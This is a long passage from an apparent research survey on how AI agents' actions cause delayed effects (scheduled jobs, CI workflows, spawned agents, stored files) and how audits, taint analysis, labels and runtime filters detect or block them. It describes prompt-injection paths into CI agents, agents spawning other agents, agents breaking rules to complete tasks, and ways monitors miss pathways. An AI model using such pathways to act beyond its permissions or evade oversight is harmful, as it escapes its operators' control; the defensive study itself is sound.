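The last five were impossible through the shell because it didn't have the necessary credentials. An operator who later gave the shell a messaging credential could restore an effect that somebody had deliberately removed.

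Five tools could schedule the agent to act later, and four of those were visible from the start. Takashita also counted six kinds of effect that would last after the harness erased the agent's working context: changing the repository, changing an outside service, publishing, sending a message, scheduling a future run and starting another agent. Disconnecting the agent from the network afterwards wouldn't undo any of these.

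The number of pathways depends on the environment. The agent classified files in its sandbox as lasting only for the session, which may be correct for a temporary machine in the cloud. On an ordinary computer, the files would remain after the session, and other programs could read them. Takashita also did not observe a real reset, so the harness might have kept or deleted more than the agent's classifications indicated.

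Starting another agent is a special case because each new agent may start more. Suppose every agent makes *b* attempts and the harness approves each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each agent then starts *bp* new ones on average. If *bp* is at most 1, the chain eventually dies out. If *bp* is above 1, the chain may grow without limit. With eight attempts per agent, the threshold is an approval rate of 12.5%. In simulations with *bp* = 1.1, just above the threshold, the population reached 100,000 agents 21% of the time, even though the harness refused most requests. A limit on the total number of agent runs prevents unlimited growth at any approval rate.

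### When the executor is a language model

A backup program reads a folder in a fixed way, so an auditor can predict what a change to the folder will do. Predicting what a language model will do with a piece of text is much harder. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in agents, describes an agent as assembling its program from text while it runs. An agent with permission to read email might use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to find password-reset links, depending on what it has read.

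A cautious auditor therefore has to assume that any text a model reads could lead it to do anything its permissions allow. If a session can read 20 kinds of text and cause 10 kinds of effect, there are 200 possible paths through that session alone. Under the same assumption, every source in the unrepaired shop was connected to every target. Even a map with this many paths can show what the agent can't do, because the model can't use a permission it doesn't have, however it interprets the text.

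Testing the model can't fully replace this caution. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) considers an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm requires predicting whether the first program will finish, and no algorithm can do that in every case.

Real agents have limited memory and running time, which gives the question an answer in principle. But Franco and Gershenson prove that answering it can still be PSPACE-complete, even if the auditor knows exactly how the agent works. If the auditor can only observe the agent's responses, the worst case requires at least

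(*B* + 1)ᴸ + *L* − 1

observations, where *L* is the number of entries the agent can remember and each entry is a whole number from 0 to *B*. With 20 entries that can each be only 0 or 1, this is 1,048,595. A language model can remember many thousands of entries, each with thousands of possible values. These are worst cases that rely on specially constructed agents, so they don't show that an ordinary agent is equally hard to check. They do show that passing a large number of tests isn't proof.

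Allowing only approved programs doesn't solve the problem if one of them can run code. Franco and Gershenson point out that the danger then lies in the data the agent gives that program, rather than in which program it chooses. Their point is theoretical, and Takashita found an instance of it with the shell.

Franco and Gershenson's proof about groups of agents resembles a delayed pathway even more closely. One agent in it does nothing until it receives a particular message, and then runs a dangerous program. The agent that sends the message never runs anything. Each agent is safe alone, but together they are unsafe. Franco and Gershenson cite a real example of behaviour spreading through messages, a hacking incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

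### Can labels remove the extra edges?

One reply is that the auditor doesn't have to predict the model if another program limits what each text can influence. The program labels every text with its origin, such as the owner, a colleague or an unknown website. A model may use any part of what it has read, so whatever it writes receives all the labels of its inputs:

*L*(output) = *L*(input₁) ∪ *L*(input₂) ∪ … ∪ *L*(inputₙ)

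An effect goes ahead only if the owner trusts every origin on the label to cause it. Takashita mentions the defence CaMeL, which attaches permissions to data and checks them at each tool call. Another defence, Progent, sets rules for each tool and can tighten them without approval but not loosen them.

These rules can remove edges, because they hold even if the model follows a malicious sentence. In the example with 200 paths, suppose 15 of the 20 kinds of text come from outsiders, and the rules let each of those influence only two kinds of effect. The other five kinds of text can still influence all ten kinds of effect, which leaves 5 × 10 + 15 × 2 = 80 paths.

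But people often want outside text to influence what an agent does. A shop may need its agent to read a supplier's email and update a price. The agent can't do that task unless the update is allowed, and allowing it would restore the edge.

A restricted reader can instead limit what passes along the edge. One model reads the email and may return only a price between $1.00 and $3.00. A second model, which never sees the email, updates the price table. An instruction to email every customer can't get through, because the first model can return only one of 201 prices. The shop can decide in advance whether it could tolerate every one of them. But the supplier can still send a wrong price within that range. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest this matters, since planted false facts caused harm more often than planted instructions did.

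Delays create a further problem, because labels have to be kept when the text is stored. If an agent summarises a website in its notes and doesn't record where the summary came from, the next session may treat the summary as the owner's text. The same can happen when text passes through a database or a backup. Any program on the path that drops the label restores all the edges that the label had removed.

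Keeping every label has the opposite disadvantage. After an agent reads one untrusted page, everything it writes in that session carries the page's label, and so does everything an agent writes in later sessions after reading notes from that one. The rules may soon block most useful work. Somebody then has to approve text for wider use, and each approval is safe only if that person notices anything harmful in the text.

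Labels also don't protect against mistakes by people the owner trusts. The request to tidy the shared drive came from the office manager, so its label would have allowed the agent to rename "Invoices". Labelling is therefore most useful against prompt injection, and works best when a task needs only a few simple values from outside text. An auditor should remove an edge from the map only after confirming that a program outside the model enforces the restriction and that every stored copy keeps its label.

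### Complete for a stated model

An audit can still be complete in a limited sense. If the auditor's map includes every connection in the real system, a search of the map that finds no path to a target proves that there isn't one. A missing connection weakens this guarantee, while an extra one only causes false alarms, so an auditor should include doubtful connections, even if black boxes then produce the crowded maps that ECSS warned about.

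The proof can't establish that *M* is complete. Takashita discovered this when he used his checker on a second application, a note-taking program. The checker found three entry points that could reach a dangerous function, but there were 11. It had missed some messages between parts of the program and hadn't recognised an alternative way of writing a module's name. The trading application used neither feature, so the earlier perfect score hadn't revealed these gaps. All 11 connections were intentional, and he repaired the checker in an afternoon.

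His checker helps to expose such gaps by refusing to run if it finds the code writing to a file that the map doesn't list. A company could similarly have its scheduler reject any job that isn't on the auditor's map. This works only for schedulers the company controls, so a webhook registered with an outside service could still go unnoticed.

A company can also make its system easier to analyse. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. It can reject the uncertain cases in between, so it doesn't have to classify every program correctly. For example, a company could let an agent schedule jobs from ten approved templates but not write its own scripts. The agent would lose some useful abilities, but the auditor would have ten kinds of job to examine instead of an unlimited number.

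The auditor's report should therefore state the date, the systems on the map and the assumptions about each executor. "The agent can't email all customers" is too broad if nobody has examined the mailing company's own automatic campaigns. The auditor could instead write that no path exists through the shop's systems, as long as the mailing company sends nothing without the shop's approval. The shop can then ask the mailing company whether that is true.

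## What have automated searches for such pathways found?

Researchers have automatically searched hundreds of thousands of home-automation rules and millions of CI workflows. Like the shop audit, these searches follow chains from something one person can change to an effect elsewhere. They provide the best available figures on how common such chains are and how many of the reported ones are real.

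### Rules that set off other rules

IFTTT, short for "if this, then that", is a service that connects devices and online accounts with simple rules. One rule might save every email attachment to an online folder, and another might open a window when the room gets hot.

Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017), in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, examined 19,323 published rules. They labeled each trigger and each action by who could learn about it (secrecy) and who could cause it (integrity). About half of the rules were potentially unsafe, meaning that they could show private information to a wider audience or let a less trusted source control something more trusted. One of them let strangers control a phone's wallpaper by setting it to the top-voted photo on a public forum.

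They also looked for chains, in which one rule's action triggers another rule. A person with 30 rules, slightly more than usual, would have an average of at least two rules that form a chain. More than half of these chains contained a potentially unsafe rule, and IFTTT didn't show users that the chains existed.

Room temperature can also link two rules, just as the folder's name linked the agent to the backup program. *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Wang, Datta and colleagues, 2019) describes one rule that turns on a heater by voice command and another that opens the windows when the temperature rises above 30°C. Neither rule mentions the other, but a burglar who can get the heater turned on may be able to climb in through a window.

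Their program, iRuler, draws the triggers, conditions and actions as a graph and searches it for six kinds of fault:

- A second route to an action avoids the condition that should guard it.
- A condition can never become true, so a wanted action never happens.
- One rule immediately reverses another's action.
- Two rules give opposite commands in an unpredictable order.
- An action eventually triggers itself again.
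- An action happens twice, such as a payment.

To find the first fault, the program looks for a path that contains the trigger and the guarded action but not the condition. The shop's workflow file had this fault, because one path led to a release without going through the reviewer.

Wang, Datta and colleagues couldn't see which rules people ran together, so they used the installation counts of 315,393 published rules to assemble plausible sets. Their tool, iRuler, found at least one potential fault in 66% of the sets. IFTTT's services keep their code private, so the researchers inferred the links between rules from written descriptions. Their language-processing software removed 72% of the false links, but the rest could still cause false alarms.

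*Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services*, published in 2024, cites a much lower estimate, that about 15% of IFTTT rules have such faults. The two figures may be compatible, because this one is for individual rules and the other is for sets of rules. If each rule independently had a 15% chance of being affected, about 68% of sets of seven rules would contain at least one affected rule.

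These percentages are poor measures of harm. *How Risky are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* examined 732 rules that 28 people had installed, and found that significantly fewer posed realistic risks to those people than earlier work had suggested. Many harmless rules look dangerous without their context. For example, Surbatovich and colleagues assumed that online folders were shared, although many are private. The newer study also found that many rules monitored people who hadn't installed them, a risk that the earlier labels missed.

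Later researchers added time to the graph. Yu and Liu (2021) modelled rules that run immediately or respond slowly, found nine new types of harmful interaction and confirmed them on two commercial platforms. *TAPFixer* (2024) describes faults in which different delays let one action override or interrupt another. Suppose one rule turns off the heating ten minutes after everyone leaves, and another turns it on when somebody returns. A person who comes back after five minutes could lose the heating five minutes later. A graph that shows only which rule can trigger which would not reveal this fault.

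### Untrusted text in CI workflows

Many workflows in GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, start when a stranger files a problem report or proposes a code change, and the stranger's text can end up inside a command. Taint analysis can find such cases by marking untrusted data and following it through a program.

Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues (2023), in *ARGUS*, applied it to whole workflows, including the ready-made components that many projects share. The ARGUS program works as follows:

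1. Mark everything an outsider can control, such as a report's title and text, but not its number, which GitHub assigns.
2. Put the workflow's jobs in the order in which they run.
3. Go through each step and mark any new variable that receives marked data. For a shared component, look up a stored summary of which inputs reach which outputs.
4. Raise an alert if marked data reaches a place that runs commands.

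In one real workflow, the text of a report went into a variable, then through a component that replaced quotation marks, and then into a command. Replacing the quotation marks didn't make the text safe. A program that only checked the workflow file for known bad patterns couldn't have determined what the component did.

Muralee and colleagues ran ARGUS on 2,778,483 workflows, and it raised alerts on 27,465. They checked 5,643 of these by hand and confirmed 5,298, or 94%. In 4,307 of the confirmed cases, an attacker could have compromised the project.

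ARGUS reportedly found more than seven times as many vulnerabilities as two earlier scanners, but this figure seems to compare total alerts. Of the 5,298 workflows confirmed as vulnerable, the earlier scanners found 1,075 and 1,731, so ARGUS found about five times as many as one and three times as many as the other. The alerts that only the earlier scanners raised were all false.

It is less clear how many faults ARGUS missed. The researchers checked 100 workflows that it had passed and found nothing wrong. But with a sample that small, the true rate of missed faults could still be as high as 3%, or about 80,000 workflows, far more than the number with alerts. ARGUS also didn't follow data through files, and it couldn't analyse components packaged with their own software as Docker containers. The gap with files matters most for delayed pathways, since the stored change is often a file.

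### Workflows that contain an agent

Ordinary taint analysis stops at a language model because the model's answer may depend on a stranger's text without copying it. TaintAWI, the program Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, follows the same cautious rule as origin labels and marks everything a model writes after reading marked text. It then follows the output into later steps and discards any path that an effective check blocks, such as a rule that only the project's maintainers may start the agent.

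The paper's main example comes from OpenAI's Codex project. When someone filed a problem report, one job gave the report's title and text to an agent, which chose labels. A second job took the agent's answer and ran a command to apply the labels. A stranger could therefore try to influence both the agent and the later command.

TaintAWI examined 13,392 workflows that used AI components and reported 519. The researchers confirmed 496 of these as exploitable, for a precision of 95.6%, and 343 were previously unknown. The search took about 12 minutes. They then removed parts of the program to see which ones mattered:

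| Version of TaintAWI | Workflows reported | Confirmed cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 519 | 496 |
| Doesn't follow the model's output | 117 | 103 |
| Doesn't follow data between steps and jobs | 102 | 89 |
| Doesn't analyse scripts | 462 | 442 |
| Ignores checks that block a path | 881 | 496 |

So most of the dangerous paths continued past the agent into an ordinary program. ARGUS found only 66 of the 496 cases, even after the researchers specified where the prompts were, because it stopped following the text at the prompt. This comparison favours TaintAWI, since the 496 cases came from its own reports. To look for cases TaintAWI had missed, the researchers sampled 400 alerts that the four competing tools had raised but TaintAWI had not, and 13 were real. Those tools raised about 6,000 alerts in total, including some duplicates, so TaintAWI could have missed more than 100 cases.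 This estimate excludes any case that all five tools missed.

Wang, Hou and colleagues left out attacks through caches. The attack on Cline used a cache, so the best current search would probably have reported that the text reached Cline's agent but missed the path from the agent to the release.

### Old copies that a search overlooks

Software projects often keep a separate copy of the code, called a branch, for each version they still support. Each branch has its own workflow files, and a faulty one may do nothing until someone builds that version. Knight had a similar problem when it updated seven servers but not the eighth.

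Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, found 69,865 security fixes on the main branches of 24,238 projects, then checked 474,490 release branches for the same faults. The faults were still present on 224,392 branches, which was 47% of all those checked and 74% of those that contained the workflow. When developers deliberately copied a fix to an older branch, they took a median of 243 days.

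The scanner was accurate enough to make these figures believable. In a check of 200 files, 96.8% of its findings were correct, and it found 99.1% of the weaknesses that the researchers identified. The problem affected a smaller share of projects than of branches. Only 30% of projects had an affected branch, and those projects averaged about 31 affected branches each. Some of these branches may never run again, but 54% of a sample of them had received changes within the previous two years.

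A scan of only the main branches would have missed all of these copies. An auditor who fixes a fault in a workflow file should therefore also search the older branches for it.

Reading the files isn't always enough to find a pathway. *GitInject* (2026) describes tests of AI-powered workflows run on GitHub itself, in temporary projects. The most serious weaknesses came from the way a standard GitHub component stored credentials. No existing simulator had modelled this behaviour, so a search based on one would have missed these weaknesses.

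### Permission paths in networks and cloud accounts

A permission-path graph is a kind of attack graph in which each point is a level of access, such as an ordinary user's account on one computer, and each arrow is a step that leads to more access. For example, an agent in a cloud account may lack permission to delete a database but be able to edit a program that runs under an administrator's account. The graph then has an arrow from the agent to the administrator and another from the administrator to the database.

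These graphs can also include how difficult each step is. If *dᵢ* is the skill needed for step *i*, the least skill an attacker needs to reach the target is

*D* = min over paths *p* of (max over steps *i* in *p* of *dᵢ*)

*D* is the difficulty of the hardest step on the easiest path. *Trial of attack graphs for analysing the cybersecurity of industrial control systems* (Few, 2021) illustrates this with a small network. An attacker of intermediate skill can get from the internet to a firewall, but both routes from there to the machine controller include an advanced step, so *D* is "advanced". To make an attacker complete two advanced steps, the defender has to strengthen the part that all the routes share, because strengthening only one of the onward routes leaves the other unchanged.

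Ofgem, the British energy regulator where Few worked, tested the method on a real control system belonging to a gas or electricity company. The company supplied a list of its equipment, network diagrams, firewall rules, a record of which programs ran where, and a list of the equipment whose loss would matter most. Two consultants spent about 200 hours over three months turning this into a model with 250 objects and 580 relationships. That is nearly 50 minutes per object, not counting the time spent by the company's staff, whom the consultants typically asked for more information each week.

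The software then searched all the paths and found none that was easy to exploit. It predicted that if two steps were made harder, an experienced tester would need 4.5 times as long to break in. Fixing weaknesses elsewhere made very little difference. The company already knew about the paths but hadn't known they were the easiest, so the trial helped it decide what to repair first.

The trial doesn't show how many paths the model left out, because nobody compared its results with an independent attempt to break in. The participants largely ignored the predicted times and paid attention to how those times changed. According to Few, such software can give a false sense of precision, and people can adjust a model until it produces the answer they want.

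A company could save time by importing data from network monitoring tools, but these tools record only the connections that programs use. According to Few, two computers might never exchange data because a firewall blocks them or because no program has needed them to. In the second case, an agent might later cause them to exchange data.

### A safety limit calculated from an agent's logs

The searches so far examine the environment before anything goes wrong. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) instead put a filter between an agent and its tools and calculate the greatest chance that the agent could cause harm during a task. They have tested the method on a small scale.

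An engineer first describes the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write. Each combination of answers is a state *s*. The engineer also lists the states that each action could lead to, and logs of earlier tasks provide estimates of how often it leads to each. Because the logs are only a sample, the method allows a range of probabilities, *C*(*s*, *a*), around each estimate. It then works backwards from the harmful states:

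*V*₀(*s*) = 1 if *s* is harmful, and 0 otherwise

*V*ₖ(*s*) = max over permitted actions *a*, and over *q* in *C*(*s*, *a*), of Σ *q*(*s′*) *V*ₖ₋₁(*s′*)

Here *V*ₖ(*s*) is the highest possible chance of harm within *k* more steps, and *q*(*s′*) is the chance that the action leads to state *s′*. Harmful states keep the value 1, and stopping the task is always allowed and safe. If the value for the starting state is too high, the program forbids actions one at a time until it is low enough.

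The calculation assumes that the agent always chooses the worst permitted action, so it doesn't depend on which model is in use. If the logs contain too few examples of an action, the method assumes that any one of that action's listed outcomes could be certain to follow. It can therefore block a harmful action that no agent has tried.

Baheri and Wei tested this in a simulated file system. The agent had to change a file in a protected folder after getting confirmation. It could cause harm by changing the folder's permissions too early and then editing or deleting something there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. They built the filter from 4,000 logged tasks in which a well-behaved agent did neither.

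A simpler filter treated anything absent from the logs as impossible. It calculated a risk of zero, but an agent trying to cause harm always succeeded. The new filter stopped such an agent every time and forbade only 4.2% of the possible combinations of state and action. A third filter, which blocked everything that was rare in the logs, was also safe but forbade 80.2%.

They then tested the new filter with a scripted agent and six configurations of small language models, for 150 tasks each. In about a quarter of the tasks, a file contained a prompt injection telling the agent to delete records and send them out. None of the 1,050 tasks ended in harm with the filter, while without it the share ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the agent. One model also succeeded more often with the filter, in 38.7% of tasks instead of 3.3%, because it went back for a confirmation it had skipped after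 the filter blocked a premature step.

The language models were much weaker than current ones, but that matters less than usual because the calculation already assumes the worst possible choices. The engineer's description matters more, because the guarantee no longer holds if the description leaves out a possible result of an action. When the researchers deliberately removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test on the logs detected the problem, but they caution that passing the test doesn't prove that a description is complete.

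The method handles delayed effects poorly because its limit covers only harm before the task ends, which in this test meant within ten tool calls. It also assumes that an action has the same possible results at any time, which wouldn't be true with a job that runs at 2 a.m. unless the engineer added the time to the description. The filter would have let the agent rename the "Invoices" folder because the backup didn't fail until Sunday. An engineer could prevent this by adding a fact such as "another program reads this folder", but only if they already knew about the backup program.

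### A proposed check on workflows

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes checking an agent's instructions, tools and rules before it runs. The essay includes no experiment.

In their example, an agent handles refunds. Before paying one, it should have established that the order exists, that the customer has returned the item and that the amount is allowed. A program would explore every route through the workflow and flag any on which the agent could pay the refund too early. If *R* is the evidence that a refund requires and *E*(*p*) is the evidence that route *p* is sure to have collected, the workflow passes only if

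*R* ⊆ *E*(*p*) for every route *p* that leads to a refund

Suppose two routes include every check, but a third, for regular customers, doesn't include the check that the item has come back. The program would flag the third route even if no agent had ever taken it. Testers who only watched the agent might never see it. The program could also expose an instruction that the agent can't follow properly, such as having to issue refunds when none of its tools show whether an item has arrived.

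The proposal is promising for delayed pathways because it focuses on what must be true before an action. For example, "nothing else reads this folder" could be a condition for renaming a folder. But somebody would have to write that condition, and the agent would need a way to check it. Evidence can also become outdated, as in Barke and Murali's example of a calendar agent that checks whether someone is free and books the meeting much later. They recommend a separate check while the agent runs.

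They also warn that an agent may rewrite its own memory, plans or instructions, so the workflow that runs later may differ from the one that passed the check.

### Links that none of the searches cover

The searches differ mainly in what they count as a link and where they get their links from:

| Search | What a link means | Where the links come from | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFTTT rules | One rule's action can trigger or affect another rule | Published rules and their descriptions | Tested on large collections, but overstated real risk |
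| CI workflows | Untrusted text can reach a command or an agent | Workflow files and the code of shared components | Tested, with about 94–96% of checked reports correct |
| Attack graphs | One kind of access leads to another | Company documents and staff | One industrial trial, no error rate |
| Runtime certificates | A tool call can change the agent's situation | An engineer's description and logs | Tested in small simulations |
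| Workflow reachability | One step can follow another | The agent's instructions, tools and rules | Proposed only |

The two CI searches look for pathways that start with text submitted by outsiders who can't edit the workflow file. The shop's agent could edit that file, but neither search would treat the file as a source, so both would miss the path from it to a release. The searches could be extended to cover everything an agent can write, but they would then produce far more alerts for many projects.

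The path from the shop's price table to its customers is even harder to find. A permission graph could show that the import's account can change production prices, but not that a price cut sends an email. A search of trigger-action rules could find that link if its collection included the webhook's rule, but it wouldn't show that the agent can edit the price table. The runtime filter would stop counting when the agent's task ended, hours before the import ran.

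Several kinds of link are missing from all five searches as their developers describe them:

- from a file that an agent leaves on a computer to a scheduled job that reads it
- from a cache that one CI workflow fills to another workflow that uses it
- from an agent's notes to what it does in a later session
- from a database record to an outside company's webhook
- from a published piece of software to the computers that later install it

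Most of these links cross from one system to another, and often no single person is responsible for both. Joining the existing graphs would be difficult because each can use a different name for the same thing. The price table might be listed as a file in the agent's permissions, an input in the import's settings and a product list in the mailing program. Unless someone records that these are the same table, a search of the combined graph won't be able to follow a change from one system to the next.

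## How can delayed effects be stopped or traced when an audit misses a path?

An audit can miss a path because its map left out a connection or because somebody added one later. Every delayed pathway still needs a stored change, a trigger and an executor, so an operator who blocks any one of them prevents the effect without knowing the rest of the path. If nothing blocks the effect, the operator has to trace the harm back to its cause afterwards.

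### Protecting files that can start something

Claude Code gives extra protection to some files that other programs run or take settings from. According to Anthropic, these include shell start-up files, the Git folder that holds hooks, and the settings for code editors and for several package managers and build tools. Standing permission to edit files doesn't cover the protected ones. Depending on its mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve a write to one of them, refuses it, or sends it to a classifier, a second model that checks whether the action goes beyond the user's request. One mode skips this protection, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines.

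The list omits CI workflow files and ordinary build files. In ordinary sessions it also exempts the agent's memory files, presumably because approving every note would be tiresome. Xu and colleagues' attacks used such a file.

Under a separate rule, the classifier blocks the agent from committing or uploading a CI workflow that would send secrets to a new destination when it runs, even if the upload doesn't start the workflow. To override the block, the user has to approve both the upload and what the workflow will do. This rule directly targets a delayed effect, but it deals mainly with leaks, so it might not catch a workflow that releases a faulty app.

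OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a shorter list for its coding agent, Codex. By default, Codex can edit its workspace except for the .git, .agents and .codex folders, which the operating system keeps read-only. This interferes with routine work, because saving a new version of the code in Git requires writing to .git. According to OpenAI's note on the code change that introduced the rule on Macs, the save fails until the user approves it.

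Operating-system protection can have gaps too. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which runs all of Claude Code in a sandbox, blocks writes to Git hooks and shell start-up files in the main project folder. On a Mac, it checks each write as it happens, so it also covers other projects that the agent downloads. On Linux, it lists the files to protect only once, at launch, so it doesn't cover projects added later. Anthropic therefore advises that after an unattended run, users review the folders they left writable and, on Linux, anything else the session created.

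Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requested actions are probably harmless, but the high rate also fits the earlier concern that people stop reading prompts they see often. The classifier replaces many of these prompts but adds a short delay and, for some customers, extra usage charges.

A list of risky file names will always leave out items that are risky only in one particular company, such as the "Invoices" folder.

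### Approving, expiring and listing triggers

An operator can instead let the agent write the change but control when anything acts on it. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (GitHub, 2026) explains that GitHub treats its own coding agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor. When Copilot proposes a change, the project's CI workflows don't run until a person approves them, which slows the work by delaying test results. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this approval requirement, although GitHub warns that unreviewed code might then gain write access to the project or read its secrets.

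GitHub also lets administrators restrict who may start workflows and which events may start them. According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, this feature is in public preview, and a company can use it to let someone contribute code without letting them run CI. Administrators can first test a rule in a mode that only reports what it would block, to avoid disrupting existing workflows.

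These rules check who starts a workflow, but someone else may have written its instructions. Suppose the shop's agent edits the workflow file on Monday without starting anything, and an engineer uploads unrelated code on Tuesday. The upload starts the workflow, which the engineer is allowed to do, so the agent's edit takes effect. To close this path, the shop would also have to require a review of the file.

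Since July 2026, when GitHub identifies a workflow run in a public project as potentially malicious, it holds the run until a collaborator with permission to edit the project approves it while logged in to the website (GitHub, 2026). GitHub designed the hold for attackers who use stolen credentials to add harmful workflows, so it may do little to stop an agent's honest mistake. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that GitHub hasn't disclosed how it selects these runs or how many false alarms it expects.

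Approval just before the final effect requires the least knowledge of the path. Since May 2026, npm, a service that distributes JavaScript packages, has offered staged publishing. According to GitHub, a new version waits for a further approval, with a second proof of identity, even if the uploader had valid credentials. The person approving it doesn't need to know which workflow, cache or agent produced the release. A check like this might have stopped the unauthorised release of Cline, which apparently needed only a credential that Cline had failed to cancel. The drawback is that a person must approve every release, which would be a nuisance for a team that publishes several times a day.

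Expiry limits how long a trigger can wait. Anthropic says recurring jobs in Claude Code sessions expire after seven days to limit how long a forgotten job can run. Suppose a daily job does harm only under an unusual condition that has a 1% chance of occurring each day. The chance of harm is about 7% over a week (1 − 0.99⁷) but about 97% over a year (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵). Expiry gives no protection against a job that does harm the first time it runs.

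Expiry can also cause harm by stopping something useful. If a backup job expired and nobody noticed, the result would be the same as renaming "Invoices". A company could reasonably apply expiry only to jobs that agents create, and warn the owner a day or two before each one expires.

A list of pending jobs lets people find a trigger before it fires. According to Anthropic, Claude's desktop app has a single page that lists tasks that run on the user's computer and in the cloud. But that page wouldn't show a backup that somebody else set up in the operating system's scheduler.

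A more useful register would include every scheduler the company controls and record what each job reads, whose permissions it uses, who created it and when it will next run. An agent could then search for "Invoices" before renaming the folder and find the backup job. The company would have to keep the register up to date, and the search could miss the job if its entry left out the folder.

### Limiting what the executor can do

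A company can keep an executor from becoming a confused deputy by running the triggered work with only the permissions that the executor and the agent share. If *P* is the executor's permissions and *Q* is the agent's, the work runs with

*P′* = *P* ∩ *Q*

Tripathi and colleagues use a similar rule when one agent gives work to another. The second agent may use only tools that both are allowed to use, its budget and access to memory can't exceed the first agent's, and any requirement for human approval carries over. In their tests, the system intervened on 94.8% of the events that broke its policies, and the agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. These results are for tasks passed between agents, so they don't show how well the rule would work with schedulers or databases.

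In CI, an organisation can choose which events are allowed to trigger workflows, so that those triggered by outside contributions run without secrets or write permission (GitHub, 2026). These workflows can still run tests, but they can't publish anything. A company could treat an agent's changes the same way and use its publishing credential only after a person has approved the release.

Limiting permissions suits builds and scripts better than jobs that combine many people's work. A nightly backup reads files from the whole company, and if it had only the permissions that every author shared, it could copy almost nothing. The executor also needs a record of who wrote each item it reads, which most programs don't keep.

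On a user's own computer, the program that later acts on an agent's change may be part of the coding tool itself. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's standard sandbox doesn't cover its hooks, local tool servers or helper commands, which run with the user's full access. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine puts them under the same limits as the agent. But someone has to configure access for each new capability, and any program the user later starts outside it still has the user's permissions.

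None of this helps when the harm requires no extra permission, as with the Sunday backup.

### Rules about the order of tool calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced Agent-C, a program that enforces rules about what an agent must do before or after a particular tool call. For example, a customer service agent must confirm who a customer is before opening an order. In one test, an agent protected by a different safety system disclosed order details to a customer without first checking her identity.

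Agent-C keeps a trace, which lists the agent's tool calls, their results and relevant facts about the tools' data. It translates the developer's rules into a logical formula. Whenever the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to a copy of the trace and uses a solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold, to check the result. If *τ* is the trace so far, *c* is the proposed call and *Ψ* is the set of rules, the call goes ahead only if

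*τ* followed by *c* satisfies *Ψ*

If a call doesn't satisfy Agent-C's rules, the model has to produce a different one. The rules can also depend on current facts, such as whether a refund would go to the original payment method. Agent-C looks up these facts with read-only functions that the tools' developers supply.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline:

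| Model | Followed the rules, without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Completed tasks, without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Agent-C's scores are perfect by design because it blocks every call that would break a rule, but they don't show that the rules covered everything that could go wrong. The rise in completed tasks is encouraging, but part of it may come from tasks that agents previously finished by breaking the rules, since the measure counts only tasks finished within them. The guarantee doesn't depend on which model the agent uses, so it also applies to the stronger models now available.

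Agent-C can't block an outside program, such as the Sunday backup, because its trace contains only one agent's calls. A rule against renaming folders that other programs read would help only if Agent-C could look up which folders the backup reads.

A rule requiring agents to clean up after themselves could help with leftovers. For example, a developer could require an agent that schedules a temporary job to delete it before finishing. If the agent tries to finish without deleting the job, Agent-C ends the session with an error, but the job stays on the schedule and can still run.

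### Predicting effects by simulating inaction

Some researchers train agents with rewards and subtract a penalty when an agent changes things unnecessarily. Comparing the world just before and just after an action misses any later effects, so Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, added inaction rollouts to predict them. These simulate one future in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing more, and another in which it does nothing from the start of that step.

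Let *s*ₖ be the simulated state *k* steps after the action, and let *b*ₖ be the state at the same time without it. One of their measures is

*D* = 1 − (1 − *γ*) Σ *γ*ᵏ*R*(*s*ₖ, *b*ₖ), summed over *k* = 0, 1, 2, …

In its simplest form, *R* is 1 if the agent could still get from *s*ₖ to *b*ₖ, and 0 if it couldn't. *γ* is between 0 and 1 and gives less weight to later steps. *D* is therefore 0 if the agent could always restore the state that would have existed without its action, and higher if it couldn't.

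Suppose the agent renames "Invoices" on a Saturday, each step is a day, and nobody can recreate Sunday's copy afterwards because the files have changed:

| Day | After renaming | After doing nothing | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday (*k* = 0) | New name, no new copy | Old name, no new copy | 1, because the agent can change the name back |
| Sunday (*k* = 1) and later | New name, no new copy | Old name, new copy | 0, because the copy is missing for good |

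Only Saturday contributes to the sum, so *D* = 1 − (1 − *γ*) = *γ*. With *γ* = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9 out of a possible 1, even though nothing had gone wrong when the agent acted.

If the simulation leaves out the backup program, the two futures differ only in the folder's name, which the agent can always change back. *R* is then 1 on every day, and *D* is 0. The method can therefore predict the missing copy only if the simulation includes the backup program, its schedule and the folder it reads. If the auditor missed that connection, whoever built the simulation may well have missed it too.

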